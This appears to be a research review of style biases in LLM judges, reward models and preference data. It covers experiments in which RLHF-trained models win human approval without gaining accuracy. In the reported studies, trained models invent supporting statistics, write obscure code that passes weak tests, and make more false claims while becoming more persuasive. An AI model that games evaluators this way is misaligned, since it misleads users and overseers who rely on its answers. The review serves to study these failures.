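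Fein and colleagues raise a related problem with methods that correct a reward model's scores for length. Researchers usually fit such a correction to many prompts at once. The correction may remove the average link between length and reward but still leave the reward model favouring the longest of several answers to a single prompt.

### Markdown preferences in judges and people

Formatting seems to affect most newer judges more than length does. *Judging the Judges* gave five models 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, and showed each pair in both orders. The share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. The preference for Markdown was larger than the preference for or against length in four of the five models,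 and about the same size in Llama.

Two people also read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. The table's last column leaves out ties.

| Judge | Chose Markdown | Chose prose | Markdown share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, combined | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
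| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |

Four of the five judges chose Markdown more often than the people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The smallest gap, Llama's, understates its preference for Markdown because Llama declared a tie on almost a quarter of the pairs, which the people never did, and almost always chose Markdown on the rest. With ties left out, GPT-4o chose Markdown exactly as often as the people did.

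The human figure is very uncertain. It comes from two annotators, one of whom was Soumik, who wrote the paper. A third person's answers were discarded because that person chose "Response 1" every time. The two annotators chose Markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on 53% of pairs, which is about what chance would produce. Even so, a larger sample would have to give a very different result for the human figure to come near 97%.

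### When formatting helps the reader

Formatting can be useful, so a preference for it is not always a bias. Numbered steps make a calculation easier to follow, and a list may make individual claims easier to check. The judges' preferences in *Judging the Judges* partly fit this explanation. Claude chose Markdown every time for factual questions and mathematics but had no preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose. Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to a real readability advantage on technical topics.

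The human comparison doesn't settle the matter because it measured which version two people liked, not whether readers understood the answer better or found errors more easily. People might benefit from a layout they don't especially enjoy.

Whether a preference for formatting can outweigh an error matters more for accuracy. Equal-content pairs can't show this, because even a slight preference will decide every comparison when nothing else differs. *Judging the Judges* also used 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficially appealing features. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the strongest preference for Markdown, chose the better answer most often (83.5%). Llama, which had a weaker preference, did so least often (66.5%). Five judges are too few to show a trend, but a judge with a large style score evidently isn't always easy to fool.

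Asking judges to reason step by step before choosing helped in some cases. It raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87% and reduced its preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, which is still a strong preference.

### How answer length changes the style score

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) measured formatting preference and factual accuracy in three more recent judges. In the formatting test, each judge saw the same true answer twice, once plain and once with a bullet point in front, and had to choose the more faithful version. The style score is the share of choices that went to the bulleted version.

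| Judge | One or two words, English | One or two words, Turkish | 16 words or more, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

DeepSeek preferred plain text for very short answers and bullets for longer ones. A style score measured on one-word trivia answers may therefore be a poor predictor of how a judge treats biographies or essays, where its preference could even be the opposite.

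The plain version always came first, so these scores may partly reflect a preference for one position. Gemini's near-zero score could mean that it favors answers without bullets, or that it picks the first answer when the two are otherwise identical. *Judging the Judges* avoided this problem by reversing the order.

In the accuracy test, where judges chose between a true answer and a false one, GLM chose the true answer 99% of the time and DeepSeek 100%. Both judges clearly preferred some formatting when the answers had the same content, but these preferences hardly affected their choices when one answer was false. The test was easy, because the false answers contradicted a source text and Ballı never gave a false answer better formatting than the true one.

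In Ballı's first version of the experiment, GLM falsely appeared to be 32 points less accurate in Turkish than in English. A setting meant for the judges' one-letter replies had also cut off many of the model-written false answers after a few words. The gap remained when the sample was ten times larger and in a follow-up experiment, and Ballı found the fault only by reading some of the answers. RM-Bench's chat questions are less prone to this kind of problem because people checked that each wrong answer contained the intended error.

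### How newer judges weigh correctness

*JudgeProfile* infers which attributes judges favor from ordinary comparisons. Cao and colleagues gave about 50,000 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets to 21 judges, the largest of which was Kimi K3 (2026). Each judge chose the better answer and separately labeled which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy, confidence and formatting.

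In the datasets the paper used, the answer with more formatting was labeled as the preferred one 61% of the time, compared with 74% for the more factually accurate answer and 59% for the more verbose one. People, other AI systems and benchmark designers supplied these labels, so the percentages don't describe the choices of the 21 judges.

Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts each judge's verdict from its judgments about which answer has more of each attribute. The table gives the average absolute value of some of the weights, where 1 is the average across all 87 attributes. The last column shows how often two judges that chose different winners still agreed about which answer had more of the attribute.

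| Attribute | Weight | Agreement when judges chose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 3.94 | 66% |
| Hallucination rate | 2.30 | 89% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.15 | 64% |
| Confidence | 0.83 | 84% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 93% |
| Level of detail | 0.65 | 93% |
| Formatting | 0.41 | 85% |

On this evidence, newer judges give far more weight to correctness than to formatting. This is compatible with their strong preference for Markdown in *Judging the Judges*, because a small weight is enough to decide between answers with the same content. There are exceptions, such as Mistral Small 24B, for which formatting had the largest positive weight of any attribute in a version of the analysis that used the same attribute judgments for every judge.

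The weights probably understate the appeal of detailed writing. Level of detail, depth, elaboration, verbosity and informativeness overlap heavily, so the regression divides the weight among them. "Correctness" also reflects the judge's belief, so if confident wording convinces a judge that a false answer is true, the regression counts this as a preference for correctness.

The agreement figures suggest that such mistakes are common. Judges who chose different winners nearly always agreed about which answer was more detailed, but they disagreed about which was more accurate in 36% of the cases where both gave a consistent view, so at least one must have been wrong in each of those cases. This figure exaggerates the problem because disagreements about accuracy are more likely to produce different winners, but even across all pairs the judges disagreed about accuracy 17% of the time.

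Many newer model judges, like many human judges, may therefore have more trouble recognizing errors than penalizing them. Giving judges something to check the answers against may help. Ballı's judges had a source text, and the two with reported scores almost never chose the false answer.

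## Analyses of the preference datasets used in training

Reward models learn from preference pairs, so the pairs may explain why many of these models score lists and unhedged answers so highly. Several research groups have counted how the preferred answers in public preference datasets differ from the rejected ones, though the differences are harder to interpret than to count.

### Why a raw count can mislead

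Suppose annotators ignore formatting and pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. Suppose also that, because stronger models use more lists, the answer with the list is better in 75% of the pairs where only one answer has a list. Annotators will then choose the list answer in 65% of those pairs (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), even though the lists don't influence their choices.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Skywork pools several datasets, including one built to counteract known biases, so other collections may be more or less skewed.

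If lists predict which responses annotators chose, a reward model can learn to score lists highly whether or not any annotator cared about them. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can learn a feature even if it did not cause people's choices. The language model can then earn a higher reward by adding lists, without improving anything else. Raw counts are therefore fairly good evidence of what training might reward, though weak evidence of what annotators like.

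### Length

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the average number of words in preferred and rejected answers in four datasets.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed sources | 167 | 140 | 19% |
| LMSYS-Arena (Chatbot Arena votes) | People | 192 | 160 | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
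| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | 13% |

The preferred answers were longer in every dataset. The large length gap in AlpacaEval doesn't prove that GPT-4 favors longer answers more than people do, because the datasets contain different answers. AlpacaEval compares answers from 258 models of very different quality with GPT-4's, and the better models may write longer answers.

For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average rating determined the label. Zhang and colleagues think this may be why style differences were smaller in this dataset. If so, developers could reduce the bias by changing what they ask judges. However, the answers also came from different models, which could explain the smaller differences.

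To isolate the effect of length, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them wordier, then rewrite the wordy versions to make them plainer, so that both answers in a test pair had any quirks that rewriting introduces. Preference models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time, which is a moderate bias. Some of the length gap in ordinary data probably reflects useful content.

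Padding also does little harm to accuracy because, unlike the extra detail in FLAME's biographies, it adds no new claims. A related test suggests that reward models don't always favor detail. Given a choice between a few specific claims and many vague ones, they favored the vague answer much more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on over half of the pairs. Vague claims such as "exercise supports health" are hard to get wrong, so rewarding them could even raise factual precision while making answers less useful.

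### Lists and bold text

There is stronger evidence than the 65.5% figure that people reward formatting itself. Movva and colleagues trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, then had a language model describe each difference in words. They estimated how well each difference predicted people's choices when length was held constant. In votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), using Markdown raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points.

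Better models might still use more Markdown. Community Alignment, another dataset in the study, largely avoids that problem because a single model wrote all four answers to each prompt. In that dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the predicted win rate by 48 points. Annotators also explained some of their choices, and one wrote that a list made a cycling route easier to read and understand.

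Movva and colleagues found that the use of paragraphs divided Community Alignment's annotators more than any other feature, and they estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute most disagreements in the datasets they examined to causes such as response style or an underspecified task. Collecting more labels won't remove differences in taste, and a single reward model will mostly learn the majority's taste.

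The rewriting experiment gives a similar result with content held roughly constant. Preference models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often as the reward models did. That human preference is much stronger than the 57% for Markdown in *Judging the Judges*, which relied on two readers. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited 300 participants but told them to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", which probably exaggerated the effect.

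Raw counts can mislead, as they did for jargon. Annotators chose the answer with jargon slightly more often in the training data, but people liked jargon less when a rewrite changed nothing else. Jargon in ordinary answers presumably accompanied something annotators valued, such as expertise. The reward models still learned to favor jargon, and they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that differed only in jargon. Further training on pairs in which jargon had been added to the rejected answer cut that disagreement by 17 percentage points, without noticeably changing the models' scores on a general test of reward models.

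### How little biased data changes a reward model

Zhang and colleagues tested how many training pairs that prefer a list it takes to make a reward model favor lists. They took up to 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, removed every pair containing the format they were studying, and added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained reward models on this data and tested each one on 200 new pairs of the same kind as those they had added.

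| Biased pairs added | Chose bold version | Chose list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Adding at most about 100 pairs raised the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%, and adding 500 raised it to 77.5%. But these conditions made it very easy to create a bias, because the added pairs all favored lists and differed only in format, and the rest of the data contained no lists to contradict them. Human choices are much less consistent, so a slight skew in a large dataset may have less effect than these numbers suggest.

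In a less artificial comparison later in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues left the formatted pairs in, and the reward model chose the list version 92.5% of the time and the bold version 89%. UltraFeedback had the less pronounced style differences of the two datasets, so ordinary GPT-4 labels can produce a very strong preference for formatting without anyone deliberately introducing it.

The preference for lists also seems to have been largely unnecessary. A modified reward model, trained to separate the score for lists from the rest of the score, scored the list version higher only 54% of the time. Its accuracy on the four parts of a general benchmark was about the same or better. That benchmark excluded pairs in which only one answer was formatted, so it doesn't measure the effect of the change on those pairs. Deleting formatted pairs worked less well, because it discarded 57% of the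 data and made the reward model less accurate.

The bias carried over to language models. DPO made a Llama 3 model use more lists and bold text with every reward model tested, even the one trained without formatted pairs. Methods that repeatedly generate and score new answers during training (PPO and a repeated version of DPO) increased formatting more than a single round of DPO did. At least for formatting, this supports the second link in the common explanation, that training amplifies what judges reward.

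Still, the skew in a dataset doesn't reliably predict the resulting model's preferences. Zephyr, a model trained with DPO on a version of UltraFeedback, had no preference for lists. It favored answers with exclamation marks 72% of the time, even though exclamation marks were slightly less common in that dataset's preferred answers (22.5%) than in its rejected ones (24%).

### Certainty and hedging

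Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of certainty ("I'm sure") and uncertainty ("I think", "perhaps") in four datasets used to train an open reward model. Contrary to their expectation, annotators did not favor certainty. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of preferred texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, and expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% and 5.02%. Annotators slightly preferred plain statements to texts with either kind of expression.

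A model therefore gains nothing by saying it is certain, but it may gain a little by dropping "I think". A plain statement can sound just as confident to a reader as one that expresses certainty. In a trivia game with 25 participants, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that began with an expression of certainty.

These counts don't control for correctness, so annotators may have rejected some hedged texts because they were wrong or unhelpful. In a separate test of nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions, Zhou and colleagues found that 53% of answers expressing certainty were right, compared with 32% of those expressing uncertainty. An annotator who cared only about accuracy would therefore also have rejected more of the hedged answers.

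Their test of the reward model avoids this problem. They had it score only the opening of a reply to a question about a capital city, such as "I think it's", so there was no right or wrong answer. The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of uncertainty. Scoring fragments is unusual, but Fein and colleagues later found the same penalty for hedging in newer reward models using complete answers.

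How people react to assertiveness also depends on the conversation. Movva and colleagues report these changes in predicted win rate, again with length held constant:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| Reddit | Definitive and unqualified | +8 points |
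| PRISM (often about contentious topics) | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on individual circumstances | +1 point |

The first figure overstates the penalty for hedging, because the feature includes answers that express confusion or give no substantive information. An annotator may well dislike such answers and still accept "probably" in a complete answer. PRISM's annotators disliked both dogmatic and evasive answers, which is sensible when judging a discussion of abortion or religion.

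These five figures provide little evidence about factual questions. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers because correctness might dominate people's choices on them, and because their method was unlikely to detect correctness. Their estimates therefore describe the effect of style on the prompts where accuracy matters least.

### Do annotators reward confident lists?

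Annotators prefer responses with lists, even when researchers hold length constant or have a model rewrite the same content. They also choose longer answers more often, though probably partly because of what the extra words contain. The evidence is weakest for a preference for assertiveness. Annotators in the data that Zhou and colleagues studied slightly penalized hedges but did not favor expressions of certainty, while Movva and colleagues found that definitive wording was favored in some datasets and disfavored in others.

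These studies estimate each feature's effect separately, so they don't show whether a list makes a confident claim more appealing. Training a model to write lists might also make it hedge less, because a short bullet point leaves less room for a qualification than a full sentence does. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by counting hedges in prose and list versions of the same model's answers.

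Style also leaves many of people's choices unexplained. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, used length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and quality scores given by a language model to predict which answer a person would pick. Its predictions reached at most about 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The unexplained choices may come from personal taste, chance, or the content of the answers, including errors that the quality scores missed.

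Like a preference for confidence, a preference for lists lowers accuracy only if a model's list answers contain more errors than its prose answers to the same question, and none of these studies measured whether they do.

### How much annotators penalize errors

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, included accuracy among the features they compared. They used two sets of human choices, one between replies to academic questions on Reddit and the other between answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using web sources. GPT-4o split the answers into short factual statements and judged which might be incorrect or misleading. The score for each feature was the share of pairs in which the preferred answer had more of it, minus the share in which the preferred answer had less.

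In both datasets, the four highest-ranked features were whether the answer addressed the question, how much helpful extra information it gave, how many facts it contained, and how long it was. Misinformation ranked seventh, and hallucination, meaning facts that contradicted the source, ranked eighth or lower.

Features that people dislike get negative scores, so they end up near the bottom of the ranking along with features that people ignore. The ranking therefore doesn't show that people hardly cared about errors. Irrelevant content probably also ranks low because people dislike it. Hu et al. (2023), in *DecipherPref*, found that hallucinated facts were consistently among the least favored features in human judgments, together with excessive brevity and irrelevant content.

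The sizes of the scores are also hard to compare because ties count as zero. Suppose the two answers differ in misinformation in only 20% of pairs, and people choose the more accurate one in 90% of those. Misinformation then scores −0.16. If the answers always differ in length and people choose the longer one 60% of the time, length scores +0.20. Length appears to matter more, even though these people care much more about accuracy when the answers differ in it.

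How often a feature differs between the two answers in a pair affects what a reward model learns. The model learns about length from almost every pair, but it learns about accuracy only from pairs in which one answer has more errors and the annotator notices them. Even annotators who care about accuracy can therefore produce data that teaches a reward model much more about length.

### How often the less accurate answer wins

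None of these studies counts the pairs in which the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true. The data that Chaduvula and colleagues labeled for F-DPO can't show how often such pairs occur naturally either, because it is relabeled and partly synthetic.

The closest figure comes from *JudgeProfile*, where the datasets' labels favored the answer that model judges considered more factually accurate in 74% of pairs, and the one they considered less accurate in the other 26%. The 26% is not quite the rate at which false answers beat true ones, since both answers in a pair may contain errors. No human fact-checker confirmed which answer was more accurate.

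Mistakes by the model judges probably inflate the 26%. Two judges disagreed about accuracy 17% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 9% of the time, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 20%. But judges may well share mistakes, for example by believing the same confident falsehood, and their agreement would then hide some of the errors. The rate for human annotators alone could also be different, because they supplied only some of the labels.

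A rate of 20% would not necessarily make a model less accurate. If those pairs were scattered at random, they would only weaken the reward for accuracy. But if they were concentrated on questions where the truth is hard to check and the wrong answer is fuller or less hedged, the false answer could win most of the time on those questions, and training would push the model towards it. Measuring this would require checking both answers in a random sample of human-labeled pairs and reporting the results by type of question.

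## Experiments on whether training for approval makes models persuasive instead of correct

If judges miss many errors, training a model for their approval could make its errors harder to notice, so that judges approve more answers even though no more of them are right. Testing this requires tasks with known answers and people who judge the model's work before and after training.

### More approval at the same accuracy

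Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. To get convincing sycophantic replies, Sharma and colleagues had told a model to deceive, but Wen and colleagues gave no such instruction.

Wen and colleagues' reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. They trained it with PPO against two reward models in turn, one fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and the other to general votes from Chatbot Arena.

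In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, but the training reward required only the two easiest. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

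In the final evaluation, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading-comprehension answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
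|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three settings, while approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise can't be due to the model getting different questions wrong.

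With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing. If about half of the answers were right both before and after training, the approval and error figures imply that the share of right answers evaluators approved also fell by about 10 percentage points.

Careless evaluation doesn't seem to explain the results. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540). When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and approval of wrong answers rose much less. So the cause was probably the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

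### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often visibly inconsistent. In one, the model began by defending option A and ended by supporting option B. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more relevant to the answer it was defending. In an example about open-access journals, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

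This fits the idea that judges reward detail whether or not it is true. But Wen and colleagues did not measure length, hedging or formatting, so their examples can't show how much of the extra approval came from each.

After RLHF, the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read. Students relied instead on running three to five tests of their own, and the programs often passed all of them. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests but every test the student wrote. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the student's first test.

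Hard-to-read code is unlikely to have been any student's reason for approving a program. Training can apparently exploit any gap in how people check answers, even through changes unrelated to the confident, detailed style that readers like.

### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found a serious problem with the reading result. The reward models scored each answer and its argument without seeing the story, and the model in training saw only the story's opening, usually about a tenth of the text. GPT-4o rated about 86% to 88% of these shortened stories as having too little information to settle the questions.

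The model therefore could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not detect when a guess was correct. That left RLHF little to reward except how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained. The stories were too long for Llama 2, so they used Llama 3.1 8B instead. They also changed the prompts, for example by having the model reason before it chose an answer. Accuracy rose during RLHF from below 50% to about 70%.

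They also ran an ablation that kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories and to a reward model that wasn't given the story.

| Version | Stories | Accuracy during RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original code, rerun | Shortened | Fell slightly |
| New model and prompts | Shortened | Stayed near chance |
| New model and prompts | Full | Rose to about 70% |

The last two rows show that access to the stories made a large difference to accuracy, but not whether it mattered more for the model or the reward model, because both got the full text together. In the ablation, accuracy no longer fell, even with shortened stories. This could be due to either the new model or the new prompts, whose effects the ablation does not separate.

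Chandna and colleagues conclude that their corrected version showed no reward hacking, by which they mean reward rising while accuracy falls. But Wen and colleagues' main result was about people, and it required only that their approval rise while accuracy stayed flat. Chandna and colleagues did not run a human study, so we don't know whether the model in the ablation became more convincing without becoming more accurate, or whether the model with full stories made its remaining errors harder to spot.

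They reran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Judges who cannot check

In their reply, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately limited the reward model's information. They argue that real evaluators with little time cannot check every answer against a long article, and that earlier experiments on supervising AI also withheld the text from the judge. They add that they never asked for deception or explicitly rewarded it, and that popular training software often cuts off long inputs.

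Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Wen and colleagues also do little to alert readers to the restriction. The clearest sign is an appendix table that lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the story.

The reply is more convincing about the evaluators than about the model. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and the evaluators had three minutes. A reward model trained on such hurried judgments may well learn little about which answers are correct. But a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document would normally include the document in the model's input.

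The result still holds for cases where judges cannot check the answers and the model usually cannot know them. In terms of the covariance condition, correctness had no direct effect on the reward, so training could make arguments more persuasive without pushing the model towards correct answers. The same situation occurs outside the experiment, for example in FLAME's biographies of obscure people. The experiment gives much less reason to expect this outcome when the model has the relevant information and its judges can use it.

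The programming result is more reliable, since students could run the code and most problem descriptions were complete. However, the training reward came from two easy tests rather than anyone's preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about preference pairs.

### Political chatbots selected for persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion and accuracy together in a much larger set of experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. In each persuasive conversation, a model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

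Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The researchers tried two ways of making open Llama 3.1 models more persuasive. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The second used a reward model trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest. This second method doesn't change the Llama model itself, so it is closer to the best-of-several sampling that Shapira and colleagues used than to PPO.

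| Comparison | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses each reply | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| SFT on persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The reward model increased persuasion by about a third, from a baseline of 7.3 points, but slightly reduced accuracy. It had much less effect on models that their developers had already post-trained, adding 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar for selecting among them to make much difference.

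Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised accuracy without clearly increasing persuasiveness, so training on persuasive text does not always make a model less accurate. Many of the example conversations came from GPT-4o, and the Llama models may have learned to imitate some of its more accurate behavior.

The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is the most striking, but the hardest to interpret. Both versions are thought to be the same size and to differ in their post-training, but OpenAI has not described that training in enough detail to determine whether preference optimization or some other change made the newer version less accurate.

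### More claims, and more false ones

Persuasion was strongly related to the number of claims the model made. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling or appealing to moral values. The most persuasive strategy was presenting facts and evidence. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of attitude change.

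With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the others. The instruction had asked for high-quality facts, so the model evidently struggled to supply that many.

In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. Accurate claims also roughly tripled, so the result is similar to FLAME's but larger.

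The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims. Telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information also did not significantly increase persuasion, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Costello and colleagues found that accuracy mattered more when a model argued for conspiracy theories, perhaps because good evidence is much scarcer for them than for ordinary political positions.

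*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025) reviews these experiments and a study of election candidates, and concludes that false claims persuaded people as well as true ones. If that is right, people accepted claims without checking them, and a model can be more persuasive just by making more claims.

The setting probably exaggerates what would happen in everyday use. Participants were paid, and unpaid people might abandon a long political discussion. Argyle also points out that opinions about less prominent policies are easier to change than party loyalties. Argyle concluded that AI is a very good persuader but probably not a superhuman one. However, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported an advantage over expert humans, in experiments that included elite competitive debaters.

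### Simulated customers, voters and social media users

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a training signal much closer to preference pairs. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two messages for each source text. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o mini with its own life story, commented on both messages and chose one.

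One training method was SFT on the message the majority preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Unlike DPO, neither method trained the model against the rejected message. The prompts included instructions to be truthful and keep to the source. GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged misrepresentation or disinformation. The table gives the results for text feedback.

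| Messages | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

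Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate. The paper's abstract reports the increases in relative terms, which makes some look much larger. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. Its misrepresentation in sales rose by 39.6%, which is only about four more pitches in 1,024.

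The abstract also pairs some figures that come from different versions of the models. Its 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama trained only on preferred pitches, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. In the version with the larger sales gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, less than the variation between repeated checks of the same kind. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

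The examples suggest that extra detail caused some of the errors. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the case's material. After text feedback, the pitch described the case as soft silicone, which was not in the product description. The untrained model's post about a bombing gave no death toll, while the post after text feedback gave 80 deaths instead of the article's "at least 78". However, the version trained only on preferred posts gave the correct figure, so asking for more detail did not always produce an error.

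Falsehoods can't explain most of the increase in win rates. Llama's sales pitches won about six points more often after text feedback, but only 0.3% more of them contained a misrepresentation. The audience must have liked something else about the new pitches, and the errors were probably a side effect of it.

El and Zou also showed pairs of these pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is almost the same as the simulated win rate and is good evidence that the gain in appeal was real. The comparisons don't show how people react to false claims, because GPT-4o flagged false claims in very few of the pitches.

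The increase in falsehoods is less certain than the increase in appeal. El and Zou had people check 20 messages for each kind of problem, which is too few to estimate the rate of false alarms when a problem affects only a few percent of messages. The results also changed when they described the simulated audience by demographic details such as age and income instead of life stories. The models' average gain in votes was larger, but disinformation in campaign statements did not increase on average. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18%.

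### How persuasion and sales differ from annotators' preferences

Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study did not choose between answers, as annotators do. The study's reward model predicted changes of opinion, and a person can find an answer useful without changing their mind. Participants also heard only one side, so they had no conflicting answer to make them suspicious.

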